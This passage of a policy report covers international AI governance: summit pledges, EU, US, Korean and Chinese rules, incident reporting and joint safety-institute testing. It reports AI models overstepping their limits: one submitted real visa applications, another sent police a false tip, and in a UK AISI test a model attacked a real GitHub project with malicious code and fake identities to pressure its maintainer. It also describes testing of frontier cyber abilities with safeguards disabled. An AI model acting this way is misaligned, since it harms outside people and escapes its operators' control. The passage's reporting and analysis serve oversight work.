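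The African Union wants explanations that fit local ways of understanding, because a technically correct explanation doesn't help people who can't follow it. In 2022 it called on Africans to set out their own philosophy, ethics and strategies for AI. The G20, whose members have opposed interests, settles for common principles such as fairness and accountability and lets each member decide how to apply them. According to Turbov, all four approaches lead to AI decisions that the people affected can examine, contest and correct.

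A rule of disclosure and a rule of prior approval are equivalent only if people can get wrong decisions reversed under both. If a bank uses AI to turn down a loan, under a disclosure rule the applicant learns that a machine was involved, but not necessarily why it refused or how to appeal. Under a prior approval rule, an official has considered the system in general, perhaps months earlier, and the applicant may never hear of it. We would need to look at cases to know whether the two rules are equivalent, and Turbov offers none. He also doesn't explain how the team coded the documents, so it is hard to tell how much two bodies had to agree on before they counted as sharing a priority.

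The idea is still useful because it replaces an almost impossible demand, that all countries adopt the same rules, with one that researchers could check. For frontier models, they would check whether two countries' tests catch the same dangerous abilities. One country might ask experts to attack a model while another runs a fixed set of questions. A regulator could rely on either method if both flagged the same models. Otherwise, there would be a real gap between the two countries' checks, even though both are called "testing".

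### Why both findings can hold

Guo and Zhang examined the laws, orders and strategies of three powers, while Turbov's team examined the aims of international organisations, few of which can compel anyone to act. Laws have to specify administrative details, such as who files which form, that a summit communiqué can leave out. We should therefore expect more variety in the national documents even if the governments behind both kinds of text agreed completely on their aims.

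The two accounts agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Turbov accepts that the international bodies differ over mechanisms and methods, while Guo and Zhang accept that the three powers share a vocabulary and can reach agreement on paper. Guo and Zhang also cite a 2024 comparison of generative AI policies by Luna and colleagues, who found that countries converge on abstract goals but diverge when they write procedures. The two accounts disagree on whether different procedures can serve the same purpose. Turbov thinks they can and that outcomes are the common measure. Guo and Zhang think there is no common measure, because the procedures track different things, from effects on rights to effects on public order.

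Turbov probably has the stronger argument on ordinary uses of AI. Governments have long experience with data protection, employment and administrative appeals, and they have found ways to live with one another's rules in those fields. But his findings barely address severe harm from frontier models. The agreed priorities he lists include security cooperation, and he warns of misuse by small groups, which could use AI for attacks that once required a state, but loss of control isn't on the list. ASEAN and the African Union both want to retrain workers, but that doesn't show their members would agree on when to hold back a dangerous model.

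The other study has a similar gap, since most of the terms at the centre of its networks concern certified products, hiring, schooling and labelled content. So one result shows agreement and the other shows disagreement, but mostly on subjects other than the risks of frontier AI, which the Bletchley summit was called to discuss. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* comes closer to that subject and reports that safety and security are a relatively consistent priority across regions. But a country can score well on such an indicator for protecting children online or securing government computers, without having any policy on frontier models.

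### Governments and everyone else

Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups what the meeting should discuss, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

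The published ranking doesn't show that governments are losing interest in safety. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes for urgent action, as the response from the OECD (2026) shows. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and capacity-building were separate themes, so a government could choose both. If the ranking comes from this question, as seems likely, capacity-building would come first even with only a few more votes than safety.

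Groups outside government were also concerned about capacity. In a joint response, the research and advocacy groups CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to set aside money for capacity-building in poorer countries and to hold states and companies to concrete commitments. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and that more than 500 submissions included requests for the process to continue after July.

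Most of the people who ranked safety first came from outside rich countries. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent public opinion in their countries. But the ranking is still evidence that concern about safety extends beyond Western governments and their experts.

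Governments have good reasons to put capacity first. A ministry with no specialists can't test a model or judge a developer's assurances, so safety work partly depends on capacity. At the Dialogue's launch, Iraq, speaking for China and the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, asked for real steps to close the gaps in AI infrastructure and skills, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Asking for capacity also means asking for money and computing power, which a government may want for reasons unrelated to safety, so the ranking alone doesn't show why a government puts capacity first.

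These submissions also include countries that studies of policy documents tend to miss. The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel found that fewer than one-third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to a UN transcript of the Geneva meeting. A comparison of national strategies therefore leaves out most developing countries, and researchers who rely on one may mistake the agenda of a well-documented minority for that of the world.

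"Safety" had a broad meaning in Geneva as well. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, António Guterres named safety as his first priority and asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. He then spent longer on children, and proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system that a child can reach. A group that chose safety could have meant a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a model that escapes its operators, or both. These problems require different skills and evidence, so the ranking doesn't show how much support work on either one would have.

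### What safety chiefly means in five policies

American policy now treats AI safety largely as a question of national security. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe a classified process for deciding which frontier models the order covers and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to them. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. It gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and leaves the government's standards institute, which includes CAISI, with a consultative role.

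The harm the order addresses most clearly is an attack on computer networks. It contains little of the concern with privacy and discrimination found in earlier American texts. At the Geneva meeting, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the use of AI in ways that preserve liberty. One change of president thus changed what safety means in American policy more than any difference in institutional tradition would lead us to expect, and the next president could change it again.

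The European meaning of safety is the broadest of the five. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and also covers the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. When the EU told the UN General Assembly what the Dialogue should cover, it listed safety and security among many topics, including transparency, gender equality, the environment and human oversight. It also asked for explicit attention to child safety, The Brussels Times reports in *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. In Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The European agenda includes severe harm, but officials have to divide their time between that and many other aims.

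Chinese policy holds that the state must balance safety and development. The World Internet Conference report finds this principle in the country's main international proposals and in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 and revised in 2025. It adds that these documents propose guidelines for trustworthy AI to address the risk of losing control of the technology. This suggests that the government's concerns extend beyond social order, although the report's lead writers work at Chinese institutions and have reason to present the policy favourably.

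According to Tanner and colleagues, policy experts at a July 2026 meeting observed that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international scientific reports. The experts disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI. Chinese safety policy therefore seems concerned with controlling both what AI says to the public and AI itself. The first concern has produced detailed rules on content, but it is harder to tell from the documents how much weight the second carries.

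Britain uses "AI safety" in a narrower sense, closer to that of researchers who study frontier models. The summary it published as chair at Bletchley Park and the Paris Declaration it signed three years later both centre on severe harm, intended or not. British and American officials could now agree quickly about cyberattacks, but might have more trouble agreeing about a model that deceives its developers.

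The New Delhi declaration, the main text that India has put before other governments, describes safety in terms of security and trust. Its emphasis on skills and computing power matches the order of priorities that governments gave the UN. India seems to want people to be able to rely on AI and poorer countries to have a share in it. The declaration may understate India's concern about severe harm, because its drafters wanted as many signatures as possible and a list of dangers would have given some governments a reason not to sign.

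## How summit promises become domestic law, or do not

A promise made at a summit can bind a developer only after a legislature passes a statute, or an agency that already has the power issues a rule, and somebody enforces it. One promise has gone a long way through this process. Companies, rather than governments, promised that each developer of frontier models would publish a document stating which severe risks it tests for and at what point it will stop.

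### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to the UK government. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and at what threshold a severe risk, unless reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". If no safeguard could keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

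Under the Seoul summit promises, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary. Home governments would advise only where appropriate. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, and hired experts can still get that help after the company adds filters and monitoring, the company has promised to hold the model back. But the company itself judges the test results.

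A day after companies made their safety pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These thresholds would have set the same limits for every company, but the Paris summit's statement did not mention them. The companies' own frameworks were due before the Paris summit. More organisations had joined the pledge by 7 February 2025, three days before that summit opened, according to the update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

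Lawmakers can adopt some parts of this promise and leave out others, because writing a framework, publishing it, setting a threshold and stopping at that threshold are separate duties. Stopping is a far greater burden on a company than writing a framework.

It is hard to tell where a lawmaker got the idea for a law. Dates settle some cases, because a summit can't have caused a law that legislators had already finished. Similar wording in a law and a summit pledge is weaker evidence that the summit influenced the law. Anthropic published a policy with thresholds in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published one that December. The wording of a law that resembles the Seoul pledge may therefore have been copied from the companies' policies, as the pledge's was.

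### Europe kept the stopping point

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their promise in Seoul, so that summit didn't shape the Act. The Act's rules on general-purpose models probably didn't come from the Bletchley summit either, since the European Parliament had proposed duties for such models in June 2023, before that summit took place.

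The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But it leaves the contents of a safety framework to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

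Under the code, a developer must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It divides each risk into tiers, decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks fall within them. This repeats the Seoul promise to stop, but now a regulator oversees it. The developer gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but publishes only a summary, and only where this helps others to assess or reduce the risks.

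The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, and a company that doesn't sign must find another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The summit's influence is much easier to see in the code than in the Act. Under the Act, the code's drafters had to take international approaches into account, and the code's sequence of framework, threshold and decision to proceed closely follows the Seoul text. Some of this structure probably came from the Seoul text, either directly or through the policies that companies wrote to keep their promise.

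The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed some of the AI Act's duties but not all of them. Tanner and colleagues explain that it defers the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. "High-risk" refers to what a system is used for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

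The duties for frontier models are separate and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, on the day the Act's transparency rules took effect. The delay is a loss for job applicants whom a faulty system rejects, but it does not postpone any developer's duty to test whether a model can help with weapons. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The AI Office has had its full powers only since August, so there is little evidence yet on whether she is right.

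### American states kept the publication

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, did the reverse. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish their whole framework, apart from trade secrets and security details, and explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's control, or commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

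SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but it does not require the developer to stop at any threshold. A company that writes a stopping point into its framework and then ignores it breaks the law. The company can still change the stopping point if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and rivals would notice the change, which may deter some companies, but it would not deter one that believed a competitor was about to overtake it.

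The summit influenced California's law indirectly. The Seoul pledge had helped make it normal for leading developers to publish frameworks, and the legislature's findings describe this as something they already did voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. The immediate causes were local, as Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of academics what should replace it.

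New York's RAISE Act lost its stopping rule before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The wording therefore came from California rather than from any summit. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

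California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for laws to close a federal "gap", including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI law seems the most likely to have come from a summit, because the country hosted the one in Seoul. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to handle incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

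The Act does not require companies to publish a framework or set a stopping point, even though a Korean company, Naver, had promised to do both. Members of the Assembly had worked on AI bills for years before the summit. Hosting the summit may have made the subject more urgent, but it doesn't seem to have caused the law or supplied much of its wording. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter to a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

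China had binding rules before any of the summits. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In the tests described in a technical document of February 2024, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

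This is a numerical threshold, which most Western frameworks lack. But it measures forbidden content, including political content, so a model could pass and still help with a cyberattack. The summits played no part in these rules. They may have influenced a voluntary pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made through an industry alliance in December 2024. The companies promised to test their models with simulated attacks and to be more open, but they did not specify a point at which they would stop.

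Britain did more than any other government to create the Seoul pledge, but has not made it law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government has not introduced a bill, so the pledge remains voluntary in Britain, and UK AISI needs developers' consent to test their models.

The table compares the pledge with the binding rules in five places.

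| | Who is covered | What they must publish | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | 16 companies at first, later more | Framework with thresholds | No fixed duty | Not required | None | May 2024; frameworks due by February 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Summary of framework, where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
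| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Framework; report on each new model | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
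| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers at or above 10²⁶ operations | No framework; results go to the ministry | Must have a system for handling incidents | Not required | 30 million won | January 2026; fines later |
| China, interim measures | Generative AI services open to the public | No framework; authorities list approved services | General cybersecurity rules apply | Security assessment by the company or an outside body | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | August 2023 |

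The strictest version of each duty is in a different jurisdiction. A law that combined the EU code's rule on stopping, California's rule on publication and New York's deadline would come close to enforcing the Seoul promise in full.

### Washington asks, but does not require

For about a year, the US federal government enforced part of this promise. In January 2024, developers of models that posed national-security risks began reporting information to the Commerce Department before release, including safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain controls over the economy. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The public saw neither the test results nor a list of the companies that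 had to report them. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump repealed in January 2025.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, restored officials' early access to AI models but made it voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order gave officials 60 days to design a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary channel for developers to approach the government before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence, clearance or permit.

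Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing. The only task the access scheme gives officials during the 30 days is to decide whether the order covers the model. A developer could take part fully without ever having to say which result would make it hold the model back.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to the Seoul pledge. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, and it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but signing was voluntary and the text seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating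 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord now has a timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire, by the end of the year, an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance. The Seoul pledge set no dates for auditors or boards, so the accord is more specific on this point. But the December milestones include no published threshold and no point at which a company will stop, and the government has named no penalty for missing a milestone.

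### Whether developers must report incidents

The federal government's strongest statements are about reporting. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model had been told to fill in a practice form. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it found the real form when the practice one failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

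The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had created on 4 October, said that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the requirement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

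The task force's next steps suggest that the statement created no legal duty. On 15 October it adopted its charter, and the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules, as Stan (2026) relates in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer describes as voluntary. On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, spoke of "requiring" companies to address harms. But the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which suggests the administration did not believe it had already imposed a duty.

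In November the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to publish a list of all the laws and rules that already apply to AI developers. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he said he wanted to reassure the public because otherwise "535 legislators" might write something that killed the industry. On 12 November he was still reporting progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

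By then the administration was also offering incentives. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Bloomberg reported that officials had asked agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. Reuters, however, described the protection as covering banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure. Both accounts describe encouragement to report rather than penalties for not reporting.

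Other laws still apply. A company that misleads customers about its safety practices may face action by the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's leaders. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. These powers let the government act after something has gone wrong, but they don't oblige a company to report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

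Congress could create that duty. A US Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for comments on a broader draft, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). The task force must send its own recommendations to the president within 120 days of adopting its charter, which would be around 12 February 2027.

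The voluntary federal practices are better designed than the binding state rules in the events they cover. They define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. They also cover near-misses, because these can reveal a weakness before it does damage.

California's definition is narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The visa applications would probably fall outside the state law, though they look like the kind of incident the federal practices describe. Companies are therefore legally required to report the rarer events, but reporting the more common ones, from which engineers could learn most, is voluntary.

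Reporting deadlines also do little when a company is slow to detect an incident. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have shortened the last few days but not the two months before detection. The federal practices address slow detection more directly by calling for developers to keep logs that nobody can alter and to reconstruct what their agents did.

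### What domestic politics lets a delegation sign

National policy also shapes what the summits agree, and this influence is often the stronger one. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. When the American delegation agreed there that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, it was repeating its own government's policy. Three weeks after Trump repealed the order, the United States did not sign the Paris statement. It later signed the New Delhi text, which relied on voluntary projects. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so an American delegation can accept an international text on safety only if the text does not imply a law at home.

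On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, El Cronista reports. The change is mainly a nuisance, but "super intelligence" has a narrower meaning elsewhere, so a text about controlling it could mean two different things to the people who sign it.

EU negotiators can easily support a declaration that asks for testing and incident reports, because EU law already requires both. They would struggle to accept one that treated voluntary measures as enough for frontier models. British negotiators can offer the expertise of UK AISI, but they can't promise that developers will have to submit to its tests, because no British law requires it.

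Domestic pressure can also push a delegation to ask for more, as Swiss members of parliament are trying to do with their motion on the 2027 Geneva summit.

Some of the authorities with the most power over developers do not take part in summits. California can fine OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there, but it does not sign summit declarations. The federal government signs them, and it is also trying to restrain the states. In January 2026 the attorney general set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a new Justice Department task force has since absorbed it. If the court challenges succeed, American developers could lose their main binding duties to publish frameworks, even though no summit text would have changed.

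### Whether national laws lead to international rules

One answer to the complaint about fragmentation is that national laws have to come first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each country first require developers to notify it of large training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. These duties would become stricter over time. Notification, for example, might become a risk assessment and then prior approval, as with rocket launches. An international agency, which could grow out of the network of safety institutes, would then harmonise the national systems and check that countries were applying them.

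Belfield also explains why a country would join. In the supply chain for the most advanced chips, only one to three companies carry out many of the steps. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified would be able to buy those chips. He expects the process to take years or decades, and thinks the first structures will create pressure to close loopholes, align standards and stop free-riding.

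There is some evidence for this. New York amended its law to resemble California's without any international body asking it to. South Korea, California and New York all settled on a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield had described as an emerging standard. A developer can also use most of the same framework and test results in the EU, California and New York. The rules in these three places have therefore not fragmented by the test set out earlier, which is whether the same evidence still serves in more than one place.

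But governments can also reverse these policies. In September 2024, Belfield counted the United States among the places where frontier regulation was already government policy, citing executive action and state bills. The executive order was revoked within five months. His plan relies on the United States to help deny chips to countries without strict rules, but it seems unlikely to do so while it has no such rules itself. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips or across many scattered sites.

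The opposing argument is that national laws make differences between countries harder to remove. Once a government has hired inspectors, companies have built compliance departments and courts have interpreted the definitions, they all have a reason to keep the existing rule. The computing thresholds are already a small example. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. This gap matters more as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

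China's system is harder to reconcile with Europe's because Chinese inspectors measure forbidden content, and developers there have organised their testing around that. A European official would learn little about the risk of a cyberattack from a Chinese test certificate, and a Chinese content regulator would not accept a European framework as sufficient. Further enforcement won't make the two systems compatible unless China adds duties on severe harm or Europe finds some use for the Chinese results.

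In an open letter of 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body rather than waiting for national systems to converge. According to Report, citing Reuters, they want the body to set standards for containing models with advanced cyber capabilities and to keep a registry of significant incidents, which should eventually be public. Until the body exists, they want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. A common registry would let researchers in one country learn from a failure in another, which would be difficult with four sets of national reports in different formats.

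The duty to report incidents to the registry would still have to come from national law, because an international body can't fine a company that hides one. Belfield's order is right for that duty but probably wrong for definitions. Governments could agree now on what counts as a loss of control or a near-miss, while California's definition has been in force for less than a year and Washington is still writing its own. Each country could then choose its own deadlines and fines without making its reports useless to the others.

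## How safety institutes test together, and who lets them see the models

Laws in Europe and California leave most testing of frontier models to the companies that build them. A government that wants its own evidence relies on a safety institute, which needs access to the model, and British law does not require developers to give it. Even so, the institutes have built the most practical form of international cooperation on AI safety. In September 2026, British testers learned that much of this cooperation depends on goodwill in the United States.

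### From an agreement to a published result

Work on a model begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two memoranda as not legally binding. The US institute also planned to work with UK AISI on its feedback to the companies, since the two governments had agreed that April to develop tests together. UK AISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

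Testers' access can go beyond querying the finished product. CyberScoop reported that, in one collaboration, companies including OpenAI gave American and British testers their models, training data and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers can measure what a model can do when the classifiers are off, and how hard it is for a user to make the model do it when they are on.

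UK AISI published results from its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The testers don't plant any weaknesses in the network. They give the model a computer connected to it, no password, and one goal: to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division.

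Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen models do this kind of original security research in its earlier tests.

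The institute calls the results a floor for what the models can do, because better software around them, a larger budget or human help could improve their performance. But the test conditions made the attack easier. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are therefore a fair floor for the models' skill, but a less reliable one for the danger to a well-run company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks by themselves.

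A developer can learn about weaknesses long before the public does, which gives it time to fix them. In February 2026 a British minister told Parliament that UK AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers. Finding vulnerabilities before release is probably the most useful thing an institute does for a model's future users, but outsiders can rarely check this work. Another minister, asked in January which companies had provided models before release, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament.

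Institutes publish their findings later and selectively. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before UK AISI published its findings, and that OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did.

Tests can also do harm. In July 2026 UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

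UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened its controls on agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An institute that wants to test a company's most dangerous models has to convince the company, and increasingly the company's government, that it can contain them.

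### The network and its members

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, when the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and no Latin American country belonged.

China was not among them either. Its counterpart body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has existed since February 2025 but has no part in the network's joint tests. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, however, so anyone can examine those models without permission. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American officials can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese models without cooperating with Beijing, but they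 learn little about the models that Chinese companies keep private or about how Chinese testers work.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, which NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced on its website. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members have spent much of their time together working out how to measure models.

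### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when asked about a text it had been given. The tests did not cover the dangers that ministers described in Seoul. The exercise was a pilot, and using harmless questions and a model with public weights let the three institutes compare their methods without exposing anybody's secrets.

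A second exercise, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, dealt more directly with safety. Singapore led it, and the testers tried two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

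The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI judge, measured against human reviewers. The second finding matters more for cooperation, because an institute that uses human reviewers and one that uses an AI judge could score identical answers differently. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks of AI judges.

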